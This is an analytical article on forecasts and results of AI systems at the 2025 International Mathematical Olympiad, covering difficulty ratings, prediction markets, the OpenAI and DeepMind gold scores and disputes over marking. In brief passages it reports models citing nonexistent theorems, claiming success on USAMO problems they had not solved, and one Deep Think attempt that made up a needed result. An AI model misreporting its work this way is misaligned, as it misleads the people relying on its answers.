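Burnham's two 5 per cent forecasts concerned what he most wanted to learn from the contest. He thought breakthroughs in other fields would be more likely if AI systems could solve problems unlike those in their training. He would learn little about whether they could from a gold medal earned by brute force. He would be impressed if AlphaProof solved a problem with no brute-force solution, and almost as impressed if it did so but failed an easier one and missed gold.

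It is hard to say in advance what would count as creative. Burnham admitted that one recognises a grinding solution on sight, and proposed comparing the AI's solution with those in the official guide for markers as a partial test. The organisers try hard to find every approach to a problem, partly to rule out unintended shortcuts, so a solution missing from the guide would more likely be tedious than brilliant. But two careful readers could still disagree about a proof, which makes these forecasts harder to score than a forecast of the number solved. The LLM forecast partly avoids this problem, because a complete solution to P3 or P6 would settle it without any judgement about style.

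### From two problems to four

Burnham began his forecast for LLMs with their USAMO results. The best public models could solve P1 and P4 but little else. Some had earned a few points on other problems, but after reading the attempts he thought they had done so by chance. The exception was Deep Think's solution to P2. OpenAI's o3-pro failed on that problem when Burnham tried it, so he thought Deep Think was the LLM most likely to solve three problems at the IMO.

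The total would then depend on the two medium problems. In Burnham's view, P2 of the 2025 USAMO and P2 of the 2024 IMO both needed careful use of standard knowledge and a fairly long argument, but no great creativity. The snail problem was also meant to be medium, yet there was no public sign that any AI system was close to solving it. LLMs might solve four problems in all if both medium problems in 2025 resembled those two P2s, but only two if both resembled the snail problem.

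His 60 per cent can be turned into a chance for each medium problem. Suppose an LLM is certain to solve P1 and P4, can't solve P3 or P6, and has the same independent chance q on each medium problem. It reaches three problems with probability

1 − (1 − q)² = 0.6,

which gives q ≈ 0.37. That would follow, for instance, if half of all medium problems are of the accessible kind and the model solves about three in four of those. The assumption about P1 is less safe than it looks. An easy problem can also be combinatorial, and a model that fails on it has to solve both medium problems to reach three.

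Burnham thought it entirely possible that LLMs would solve one or two problems, or that AlphaProof would solve two to four, but expected such a result to be hard to interpret because it could mean either that the systems had not improved or that the problems happened to be unusually hard for them.

### Geometry, obscure theorems and deliberate traps

Geometry problems raise the expected count, but Burnham thought AlphaGeometry 2 was too specialised for its success to be much evidence about AI in general. LLMs had solved the USAMO's geometry problem by long algebraic calculation. He suspected they could not yet solve much harder ones this way, but thought it might be only a matter of time. In the formula for E, a hard geometry problem warranted a high probability of being solved by AlphaProof and a low probability of being solved by an LLM.

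Obscure knowledge is much harder to allow for. Problem setters sometimes take an idea from research mathematics, and the trick may appear in a specialist journal that no contestant is likely to have read. An LLM may well have seen it in training, in which case Chen's rating is a poor guide to how hard the problem is for the model. On the USAMO, recognising the link to Gabriel graphs had not been enough to solve the problem, and nobody knew how often recognising such a link would be enough. Burnham gave no numerical estimate of this effect and planned to read the solutions for signs of advanced theorems. He wrote that using one wouldn't be cheating but might mean that the model had not needed to come up with an idea of its own.

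The problems might also be chosen to be hard for AI. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* guessed that many authors would feed their problems to an LLM and change them until it failed. Another trader gave two reasons for doing so: a problem that an LLM can solve may be too similar to old ones, and organisers might not want a public chatbot to win their contest. Others replied that the Jury's only job is to set a good test for students, who can't use AI in the exam, and that public LLMs were too weak for the Jury to worry about. Burnham also mentioned the possibility, but noted that authors could test their problems only on models they had access to, which excluded Google's unreleased systems.

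### If the results come out at all

Burnham's AlphaProof forecasts applied only if Google released AlphaProof's results, and he worried that Google might release them only if they were impressive. He wasn't sure how to correct for this. His figures were estimates of how well Google's best system of that type would do, whether or not Google released the results, so he thought they were probably too low as forecasts of a published result.

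A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose the system has a 70 per cent chance of gold, and Google would certainly announce a gold medal but would announce anything less only half the time. Then the chance of gold, given an announcement, is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82 per cent.

If Google never announced failures, it would be 100 per cent, and the condition would make the forecast worthless.

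People who followed AlphaProof closely didn't know what Google would do. Jiang (2025) started a Lean forum thread, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, on 28 June. In the thread, Kelly Davis had heard that DeepMind planned to publish its AlphaProof paper before the contest, which would make a gold medal that month good publicity. Patrick Massot had heard that the team didn't want to compete, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure, but added that this might be a bluff. Kevin Buzzard worried that July might be chaotic, since nobody knew who would enter or who would keep quiet about a poor result. In the end, Google announced a result for Deep Think, an LLM, so Burnham's condition was not met.

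Jiang predicted that more than 30 models would score between 1 and 7 points, the best general LLMs would score 8 to 21, and Google's internal system would score more than 30 and probably closer to 42. Jiang also thought that OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI were probably building systems for the contest in secret. Since 21 points is three full solutions, Jiang and Burnham had similar expectations of the publicly known LLMs. Jiang was more optimistic about Google, but didn't say which problems would have to come up for Google to score that high.

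Forecasts in points also depend on who marks the solutions. Ralph Furman suggested in the same thread that any student with DeepMind's four solutions from 2024 would surely have picked up the one extra point needed for gold. Joseph Myers disagreed, writing that the most obvious ideas on a P3 or P6 may earn nothing and that coordinators are good at rejecting team leaders' vague arguments for marks. Myers wanted the same coordinators to mark AI solutions, and wanted the system itself to choose which attempt to submit. If people picked the best of 100 attempts, the score would also measure their judgement.

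### A difficulty ceiling on 25 old papers

Forecasters who don't want to judge each problem's style can start from difficulty alone. The June 2025 version of Chen's table has ratings for all 150 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024. The table below shows how many of the 25 papers would have led to each result for a system that solves every problem up to some rating, its difficulty ceiling, and none above it.

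| Problems solved | Papers, with a ceiling of 25 | Papers, with a ceiling of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **Mean** | **3.56** | **4.68** |

The choice of exam paper affects the number of problems solved about as much as the choice between the two systems. The weaker system would have solved all six problems in 2001 but only two in each of 2006 and 2017. The stronger one would have solved all six in five years, including 2015, but only three in each of 2011 and 2017.

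A forecaster who trusted this table would have given the weaker system a 4 per cent chance of solving at least five problems and the stronger system a 56 per cent chance. One who thought the two ceilings equally likely would have put the chance at 30 per cent. Recent contests have been harder, so counting only the last ten lowers the means to 3.3 and 4.4, and the stronger system's chance of solving at least five to 40 per cent.

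According to Epoch AI, Chen later rated the six problems of the 2025 paper 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Both systems would solve five of them, as would any system with a ceiling between 25 and 45. An unusually easy P3 was a large part of the reason, since Chen had rated a P3 as low as 25 in only two of the previous 25 years. A forecaster who knew the weaker system's ceiling exactly would still have expected it to solve only three or four problems, because fewer problems are usually within that ceiling.

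### From a ceiling to a curve

Real systems don't have a sharp ceiling, so a smooth curve is more realistic. One possible choice is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((d − 30)/5)),

where d is the MOHS rating. The system has an even chance on a problem rated 30, and each step of 5 up the scale divides its odds of success by about 2.7.

| MOHS rating | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
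| Chance of solving | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

For the 2025 paper, the expected number of problems solved is

0.99 + 0.88 + 0.73 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.02 ≈ 4.5.

For the 2024 paper, with ratings of 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40, it is

0.99 + 0.73 + 0.05 + 0.98 + 0.27 + 0.12 ≈ 3.1.

The expected number solved averages 3.8 over all 25 papers, so the 2024 paper was unusually hard for such a system and the 2025 paper unusually easy. If the six results are independent, the chance of solving at least five problems is 59 per cent on the 2025 paper and 3 per cent on the 2024 paper, a much larger difference than in the expected number.

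The 3 per cent figure assumes that the forecaster knows the curve. Suppose instead that the forecaster thinks the system's even-chance point is equally likely to be 20 or 40. The expected number of problems solved on the 2024 paper is then 2.2 or 4.4, and the average of 3.3 is close to the earlier figure. But the standard deviation rises from 0.75 problems to 1.36, and the chance of five or more rises from 3 per cent to 24 per cent. Nearly all of that 24 per cent comes from the possibility that the system is the stronger one, which would do better on every problem. Very low probabilities for a good result are therefore hard to justify when a developer may have unpublished progress, even if every public model is weak.

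The curve's midpoint of 30 is a guess, in line with the rating of the one medium USAMO problem that Deep Think had solved, and the slope was not fitted to data. Using the curve also means treating Chen's personal ratings as measurements and assuming that future papers will resemble past ones, that partial credit doesn't count, and that problems with the same rating are equally hard for a machine in every subject.

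AlphaProof's results in 2024 had already cast doubt on the last assumption. If we correct for this by treating combinatorics problems as, say, 10 points harder than their ratings and geometry problems as 10 points easier, the expected numbers become 2.9 for 2024 and 4.6 for 2025. The correction makes little difference to the 2025 total because one of that year's two combinatorics problems was very easy and the other very hard, so 10 points hardly changed the chance of either being solved, and the geometry problem's chance rose by about as much as theirs fell.

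### What the markets paid for

By then, people expected an AI to win a gold medal much sooner than they had in 2021. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes median predicted dates that went from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. But during the spring of 2025 traders became less confident of a gold medal that year.

The main Manifold market on the 2025 contest accepted proofs in Lean or ordinary language, imposed the students' time limits, and required a report within a month. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* used real money and listed the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets as the sources for confirming a win. A much smaller Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, counted only models that were available or described in detail before the contest.

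| Market | When | Price of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 52 traders | Early in the market's life | 77% |
| Manifold, 142 traders | After 2 April 2025 | 69% |
| Kalshi | April 2025 | 30% |
| Manifold, 216 traders | Between April and June | 52% |
| Manifold, 294 traders | Shortly before the next price | 44% |
| Manifold, 318 traders | After mid-June | 38% |
| Manifold, published models only, 9 traders | Before the contest | 12% |

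One trader noticed that the real-money markets were at about 30 per cent while Manifold was at 70, and another replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. Kalshi's rules support that explanation, since both of its sources had set up challenges for open systems. If traders on both sites had agreed about the chance of an AI gold medal, the prices would imply that they gave these sources less than an even chance of confirming one. But the sites had different traders, and real money and play money encourage different behaviour, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

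Much of the argument on Manifold was about the USAMO. When the first scores appeared, some traders took them as evidence against a gold medal. Another replied that they showed a weakness only in LLMs, and that traders should pay attention to systems like AlphaProof. Then Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 per cent. A sceptical trader pointed out that this model was newer than those tested before it and had been tested two weeks after the contest, and hinted at contamination. One trader bet against gold because of an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao seemed to imply that AI couldn't finish the problems in four and a half hours.

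The market's creator had chosen the rules so that DeepMind's 2024 method would count if it became fast enough. A trader objected that a developer could then try many versions of AlphaProof on the new problems, and one of them would very likely succeed by chance. The creator doubted that any number of versions would solve the combinatorics problems. The objection is sound for a system that is right between 5 and 50 per cent of the time, which is what the trader had in mind, but extra attempts don't help a system that lacks the necessary idea. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether failures in combinatorics were due to bad luck or a fixed limit, and the results of one contest in 2024 weren't enough to settle that.

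The market could have fallen to 38 per cent even if traders agreed with Burnham's 70. It paid only if a developer entered the contest, kept to the time limit, won gold and told the public within a month, whereas Burnham's forecast assumed publication and he considered the time limit unimportant. If AlphaProof had been the only candidate, a 54 per cent chance that Google would publish a valid attempt would have reconciled the two numbers, because 0.54 × 0.70 ≈ 0.38. Silence from the developers would lower the estimated chance of publication without changing anyone's opinion of the systems. One commenter later recalled that the price fell from about 50 to about 26 per cent around the time of the contest because there was no news of anyone trying.

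Working at a leading lab didn't guarantee a better forecast. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO work in 2025, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a colleague asked in Wei's first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold, and that 2025 seemed really unlikely. Wei had also been too cautious in 2021, when, as a student of Jacob Steinhardt's, Wei predicted a score of 30 per cent on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

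### Ranking the actual problems

Once the problems were public, forecasters could estimate how hard each of the six would be for a machine instead of averaging over possible exam papers. Ralph Furman did this on the mathematics website sugaku.net. He ranked them, from easiest to hardest for AI, as P4, P2, P5, P3, P1 and P6, with P6 much harder than the others.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Furman's place for AI |
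|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics with geometry | 5 | 5th |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | 2nd |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | 4th |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | 1st |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | 3rd |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 6th |

Furman and Chen agree that P6 is the hardest problem, but Chen rates P1 the easiest, while Furman expected AI systems to find it harder than everything except P6. Furman's ranking puts both combinatorics problems last, as one would expect from AlphaProof's record. A forecast based on a difficulty ceiling could therefore overestimate the chance of solving P1. Using Chen's ratings, the curve above gives P1 a 99 per cent chance of being solved. If the true chance was only 60 per cent, the expected number of problems solved on the 2025 paper falls from 4.5 to 4.1, and the chance of solving at least five falls from 59 to about 36 per cent.

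A single ranking can't suit every kind of system, though. P2 was a good problem for a program like AlphaGeometry 2, but Furman thought it would be hard for a system writing in ordinary language. He expected P1 to be easier for that kind of system than for one writing in Lean, because its argument about lines and points is easier to put into words. A forecaster who didn't know which kind of system a developer would enter therefore couldn't say which problem it was more likely to fail, even after reading both.

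## July 2025: five problems solved, and a dispute over what that showed

The two best systems at the 2025 contest were LLMs that wrote in ordinary language, and each solved every problem except P6. OpenAI announced its result, from an experimental reasoning model, on 19 July. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Each scored 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off. Twenty-seven students did better, five of them with perfect scores, according to The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores*.

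### Who solved what, and how

OpenAI didn't enter the competition. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tried the IMO problems after seeing its model do well on related tasks. The model read the official problem statements and had two sessions of four and a half hours. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. A forum thread begun by Jiang, *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), collects posts in which OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had trained the model on carefully chosen mathematical data, but that the model used no tools and looked nothing up during the test. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model not built for the IMO.

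IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before it answers. DeepMind gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. The developer Simon Willison notes that Deep Think had no tools or internet access either.

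Two other companies used Lean. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, describes their results in the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

| System | Solved | Form of the proofs | Time | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | P1–P5 | Natural language | Contest limit | Three former IMO medallists |
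| Gemini Deep Think | P1–P5 | Natural language | Contest limit | IMO coordinators |
| Harmonic's system | P1–P5 | Lean | Days | Lean |
| ByteDance's system | Four problems | Lean | Days | Lean |

Publicly available models did much worse. The MathArena team ran each model four times, and in each run the model chose the best of 32 proofs for every problem. The table shows average points and omits P6, on which every model scored 0.

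| Model | Total out of 42 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

GPT-5 came out after the contest. The best score by an earlier model was Gemini's 13.3 points, or 32 per cent. Even GPT-5 fell short of the 19 points needed for bronze, and its 24 answers cost about $200. Many of Grok 4's first attempts gave an answer with no explanation. Gemini still sometimes cited theorems that don't exist, though less often than on the USAMO. Riehl wrote that none of the five earlier models produced a completely correct solution, but Burnham and Chen both reported that Gemini solved P3.

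A better scaffold made a large difference. Burnham reports that a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve P1 to P5 this way, without any additional training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* recalls that the prompts suggested induction for P1 and coordinate geometry for P2. The first hint had some value because induction is the key to P1, but it is also one of the first methods any contestant would try. A program could suggest a dozen standard methods in turn if the model could tell which attempt had worked.

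A later model, MiniMax M3, also scored 35 on this exam, according to LLM Stats' *IMO 2025*, which uses two AI judges and takes the lower mark. Solutions had been online since July 2025, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on a new exam.

### Five direct problems

In P1, n straight lines must cover a triangular array of points with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find every possible number of sunny lines. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n of at least 3.

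Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives a short proof. The edge of the triangle has 3(n − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge points. This is less than 3(n − 1) when n is greater than 3, so some line must run along a side. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3, which one can settle by drawing.

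Chen covers the reduction in a sentence, whereas the two gold-medal models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham again blames weak spatial intuition, and guesses that extra thinking time let the models work around it. A LessWrong commenter who compared the proofs thought OpenAI's followed the route most people would take, while Google's was less intuitive but neater. Burnham and the commenter agree that the proofs are valid, and the commenter was judging the overall plan more than the reduction that interested Burnham.

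In P2, the solver must prove that a certain line is tangent to a certain circle, in a diagram that starts with two overlapping circles. Burnham called it a "total grind", and both models solved it laboriously. Furman had expected this problem to be hard for a system writing in ordinary language, and the public models' scores on it support that view.

P3 is about functions f that take positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, such that

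f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for every a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest c for which f(n) can never exceed cn. The condition holds for all a and b, so one can learn a lot by substituting particular values. Setting b = a shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. A longer argument with large primes shows that, unless f(n) always equals n, f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.

If an odd prime p divides f(n), then setting a = n and b = p shows that f(n), and therefore p, divides pⁿ − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) must be a power of 2. Setting b = 5 shows that f(n) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The highest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is four times the highest power of 2 that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n. A function with f(4) = 16 reaches this bound, so c = 4. Both models used this argument with minor variations.

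In P4, each number in an infinite sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before, and contestants had to find every possible first number. For example, 72 leads to 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 leads to 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so every later number is also 78. The solution is a methodical check of cases. P5 is a two-player game with limits on the numbers the players can choose. One player does best by playing 0 until a single large number wins the game, and the other by always playing the largest number allowed. The models took the same straightforward approaches as people.

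### The tiling problem

P6 has a grid of 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns. Matilda places rectangular tiles on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The problem is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

The obvious arrangement leaves a diagonal uncovered and takes 2 × 2,025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles, but fewer are enough. In a 4 × 4 grid, for example, this approach takes six tiles, while the arrangement below takes five. Letters mark the tiles and dots mark the uncovered squares.

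```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

With a more elaborate arrangement, the large grid needs only 2,112 tiles, which is 2,025 + 2 × 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2,025. A contestant must then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer, although the uncovered squares can be placed in 2,025! ways. *Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) treats each placement as a reordering of the numbers from 1 to 2,025 and uses a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. In any reordering, the lengths of the longest rising and longest falling subsequences multiply to at least 2,025, so they add up to at least 90, the 2 × 45 in the answer. The blogger found the best arrangement without help but needed a post on AoPS to complete the proof.

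The AI systems didn't get that far. MathArena's marking scheme gave one point for an arrangement with the right number of tiles, and no model earned it. Burnham concluded that no LLM had found the answer. OpenAI's model scored 0 and submitted no solution. One of the company's researchers said the model had recognised that it didn't have a correct one. That would be a change from the USAMO in March, when models almost always claimed success. Students found P6 very hard too. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 contestants got no points on it and six solved it.

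### Nothing between 25 and 50

Writing for Epoch AI in August, Burnham argued that the contest had revealed little about what AI could do. Chen had rated the five solved problems at 25 or below and P6 at 50. Since 2000, only one other year's contest had included five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had been as hard as P6. AI's limit could therefore lie anywhere between 25 and 50, which was already known. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The contest also didn't show whether LLMs had caught up with AlphaProof, because it had no problem of that difficulty.

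The curve from the previous section shows how much this depends on what a forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose three systems have an even chance of solving problems rated 20, 30 and 40 respectively, and each system's results on the six problems are independent.

| Rating at which the system has an even chance | Chance of solving P1 to P5 and failing P6 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 57% |
| 40 | 81% |

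The result was about eight times as likely for the system at 30 as for the one at 20. Someone who had judged LLMs by their March scores should have learned a lot from it, as Burnham accepts. But he already placed the best LLMs near 30, and the result was only 1.4 times as likely for a system at 40 as for one at 30. A single problem rated 40 would have distinguished better between those two, because the system at 40 has a 50 per cent chance of solving it and the system at 30 has a 12 per cent chance.

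These figures rest on Chen's personal ratings. Burnham concedes that they are subjective but considers them as close to an authoritative judgement as anyone can get. His argument would also hold despite some errors in them. If Chen had underrated P3 by 10 points, P3 would be a 35, still easier than the problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 and far below P6.

The contest results support this. According to the IMO's figures, the average score rose from 38.2 per cent of the available points in 2024 to 43.8 per cent in 2025, even though nine students in ten scored nothing on P6. The gold cut-off rose by six points. Chen, writing as vEnhance, notes that everyone from 9th to 90th place had essentially solved five problems. So the paper hardly separated the best students either, apart from the few who made progress on P6.

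How hard a problem is for students is a less reliable guide to what was new for machines. Chen rates P1 the easiest problem on the paper and P2 easier than P3, yet the best public model averaged 2.3 points on P1 and none averaged more than 0.3 on P2. The gold-medal models solved both. Burnham's comparison with earlier systems works well for problems like P3, where Gemini was already earning most of the points. For P1 and P2, it relies on his view that long algebraic workarounds are more of the same ability, and that the public models lacked only computing time. The scaffold's success supports him, although the hints it received were for those same two problems.

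Another test gave some evidence of a limit between the two extremes. Burnham gave the snail problem from 2024, which Chen rates 35, to the version of Deep Think that was publicly available by August, and it failed all six times. This version was weaker than the one that won gold, so the test doesn't show whether the gold-winning version could have solved the problem.

### Ten proofs without a gap

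Burnham saw one real advance, in reliability. Each model could submit only one solution to each problem, and all ten proofs were complete. A model that writes a valid proof 80 per cent of the time would solve all five problems only about a third of the time, and at 50 per cent it would do so once in 32 tries. Public models were far less reliable. No program can perfectly check a proof written in ordinary language, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. The models' success suggests that training can teach such standards even without such a program. That could matter in other fields where experts recognise good work but can't write a test for it.

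A single submission can come from several attempts, however. Deep Think worked on several solutions in parallel, and Riehl compares such methods to students who work separately and then hand in the best of their solutions. This makes the comparison with a single student less fair, but being able to reliably pick out its own valid proofs makes a system more useful.

The LLMs also did better than Burnham had expected. He had given a 60 per cent chance that at least one would solve three problems, and two solved five. He had given only a 5 per cent chance that an LLM would produce a creative solution or solve P3 or P6. The easy P3 explains much of that miss. But a P3 this easy comes up about twice in 25 years, and if an LLM had a 60 per cent chance of solving it, the chance of an easy P3 appearing and being solved would alone be about 5 per cent. That leaves no probability for an LLM solving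 a harder one. The forecast was therefore rather low even on Burnham's own view of the models, but solving P3 didn't show the creativity he had meant to test for.

DeepMind's progress since 2024 also didn't depend on how hard the problems were. One model had replaced the two specialised systems. It read the problems in the same form as the students and finished within their time limit. Chen was impressed by how far language models had come in a year, but found comparisons with human medallists distracting and wanted to see how models would do on problems between the two extremes.

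Others disagreed about whether IMO ability would be useful in research. Kevin Buzzard wrote in the Lean forum that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the mathematicians there. Jiang replied that a researcher can sometimes reduce a confusion to a small, self-contained question, and that a gold medallist who was always on call could help with those. Joseph Myers objected that researchers often don't know exactly which statement they need, and have to adjust it as the larger argument develops.

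### What "officially graded" meant

Since the cut-off for gold was 35, losing one point on any problem would have turned either gold into a silver. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's IMO work, objected that OpenAI hadn't used the IMO's official marking guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. Myers believed that none of the 91 coordinators at the contest had marked OpenAI's scripts. OpenAI's proofs were also written in a clipped style. One forum member found them unreadable and thought the score would depend on how charitable the marker was, while Jiang skimmed some and found them clear. The LessWrong commenter who read both companies' answers to P1, P4 and P5 expected all of them to get full marks, though OpenAI's answer to P4 repeated itself at length without making progress.

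DeepMind's marking had critics too. A volunteer who helped to set and mark the 2025 exam wrote in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that asking a few coordinators to check a solution is very different from sending it through the contest's own process. Another coordinator explained on LessWrong that in this process markers work from a confidential scheme, hear from the team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. At the closing party, by contrast, company representatives went round with laptops asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Neither critic named the company.

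The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and said that the markers had found most of the solutions easy to follow. But he also said that the IMO could not verify the companies' methods, how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could confirm only whether a proof was correct. Correctness is most of what matters for a forecast of how many problems an AI would solve, but a forecast with conditions on time or human help also depends on facts that the IMO couldn't check.

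OpenAI's timing also caused offence, because it published its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Myers reported that the Jury and coordinators generally felt this was rude and that companies should have waited at least a week. Brown said OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony.

Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, explained why the conditions matter by imagining changes to the students' contest. The team leader might give the students days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, let all six students work together, or steer them towards promising methods. The leader might also submit only the best of their solutions, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if none was good enough. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might then reliably win gold.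 Tao didn't single out any company, but he declined to comment on results whose methods the developers hadn't disclosed before the contest.

Several of these changes resemble what AI developers did in 2024 and 2025. DeepMind used rewritten problems and extra days in 2024, and general tips and parallel attempts in 2025. Comparing the four problems solved in 2024 with the five solved in 2025 therefore mixes changes in the systems with changes in the rules. The volunteer marker stressed that the exam changed too. Based on the earlier curve, an unchanged system would be expected to solve 1.4 more problems on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one.

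Of Tao's examples, the silent withdrawal is the hardest to correct for. The IMO's closing statement said that several companies had privately tested unreleased models on the problems. It left them free to withhold their results, whereas the IMO publishes every student's mark on every problem. If five companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of a gold-medal score, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If only the successful companies announced their results, their models would look more reliable than they were, though the proofs would still be valid.

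## August 2025 to early 2026: extrapolating from difficulty levels and solving times

The hardest problem that AI systems solved at the 2025 contest was much easier than the one they failed. To predict the next contest's results, a forecaster had to guess how quickly systems would close that gap. Burnham had judged the style of each problem, which gives no rate of progress. Over the following months, researchers published data that forecasters could project forward, covering scores at each level of difficulty, the time people need to solve a problem, and which problems models solve only occasionally.

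### Almost perfect at level 5, nothing at level 9

Epoch AI sorted the 2025 AIME, USAMO and IMO problems by difficulty on its ten-point scale, which combines the AoPS ratings with Chen's. It then compared models' scores at each level, mostly using MathArena's data.

| Level | Problems | Best results after GPT-5 came out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME questions 1–13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
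| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 | GPT-5 above 67%; gold-medal models solved all three at the IMO |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 | Gold-medal models solved both at the IMO; xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy solved both at the USAMO |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 | No LLM solved either problem |

At levels 6 and 7, the models' main weakness was inconsistency. GPT-5 solved every level 6 problem in at least one of four attempts, and each of the five level 7 problems was solved at least once by at least one model. Level 6 contained only four questions, so Epoch AI also looked at 15 of the harder HMMT problems. GPT-5 scored 78 per cent on those and solved all but one at least once.

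To project an IMO score from such a table, one multiplies the success rate at each level by the number of problems at that level and adds the results. The 2025 paper had three problems at level 7, two at level 8 and one at level 9, so a system that solves everything at levels 7 and 8 and nothing at level 9 would solve five. The 2024 paper had two problems at each level, so the same system would solve four.

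The zero at level 9 is the weak part of this calculation because it rests on only three problems, including one that Epoch AI added from 2024. A system with a 63 per cent chance of solving each would fail all three about one time in twenty. If the true rate at this level could be anywhere from 0 to 63 per cent, the projection for a paper like that of 2024 runs from 4 problems, which would be no progress since AlphaProof, to 5.3, which would be a comfortable gold medal.

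The extra problem was P6 of 2024, the functions problem that AlphaProof had solved by working through cases. Epoch AI gave it to the public version of Deep Think ten times, along with P5, the snail problem, and the model failed every time. Solutions to both had been online before the model's training ended, so a success might have come from recalling them. The failures are therefore more informative than successes would have been, although this version was weaker than the one that won gold. Google reported that it scored 61 per cent on the 2025 IMO, against 83 per cent for the gold-medal version.

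Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a report that Google commissioned, describes the attempts. On P5, Deep Think gave the correct answer of 3 in four attempts, but its reasoning was worthless. It sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then claimed that some third attempt must succeed, without specifying which. In four other attempts it answered 2,022. On P6, it gave the wrong answer in nine of ten attempts. In the other, it found a function that takes two values, as the solution requires, but made up the result it needed to rule out a third. It often proved the standard early facts, such as f(−f(x)) = −x, but got no further. One might have expected Deep Think to be able to solve P6, because a Google representative had said that AlphaProof generated training data for it.

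P5 also shows how coarse the levels are. Chen rates it 35, which puts it at level 8. Epoch AI thought LLMs might be close to saturation at that level because different systems had, between them, solved all four of its 2025 problems. A forecaster who gave every level 8 problem the same high chance of being solved would have been badly wrong about P5.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory replaces the levels with a continuous scale. Exam designers use it to estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

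P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

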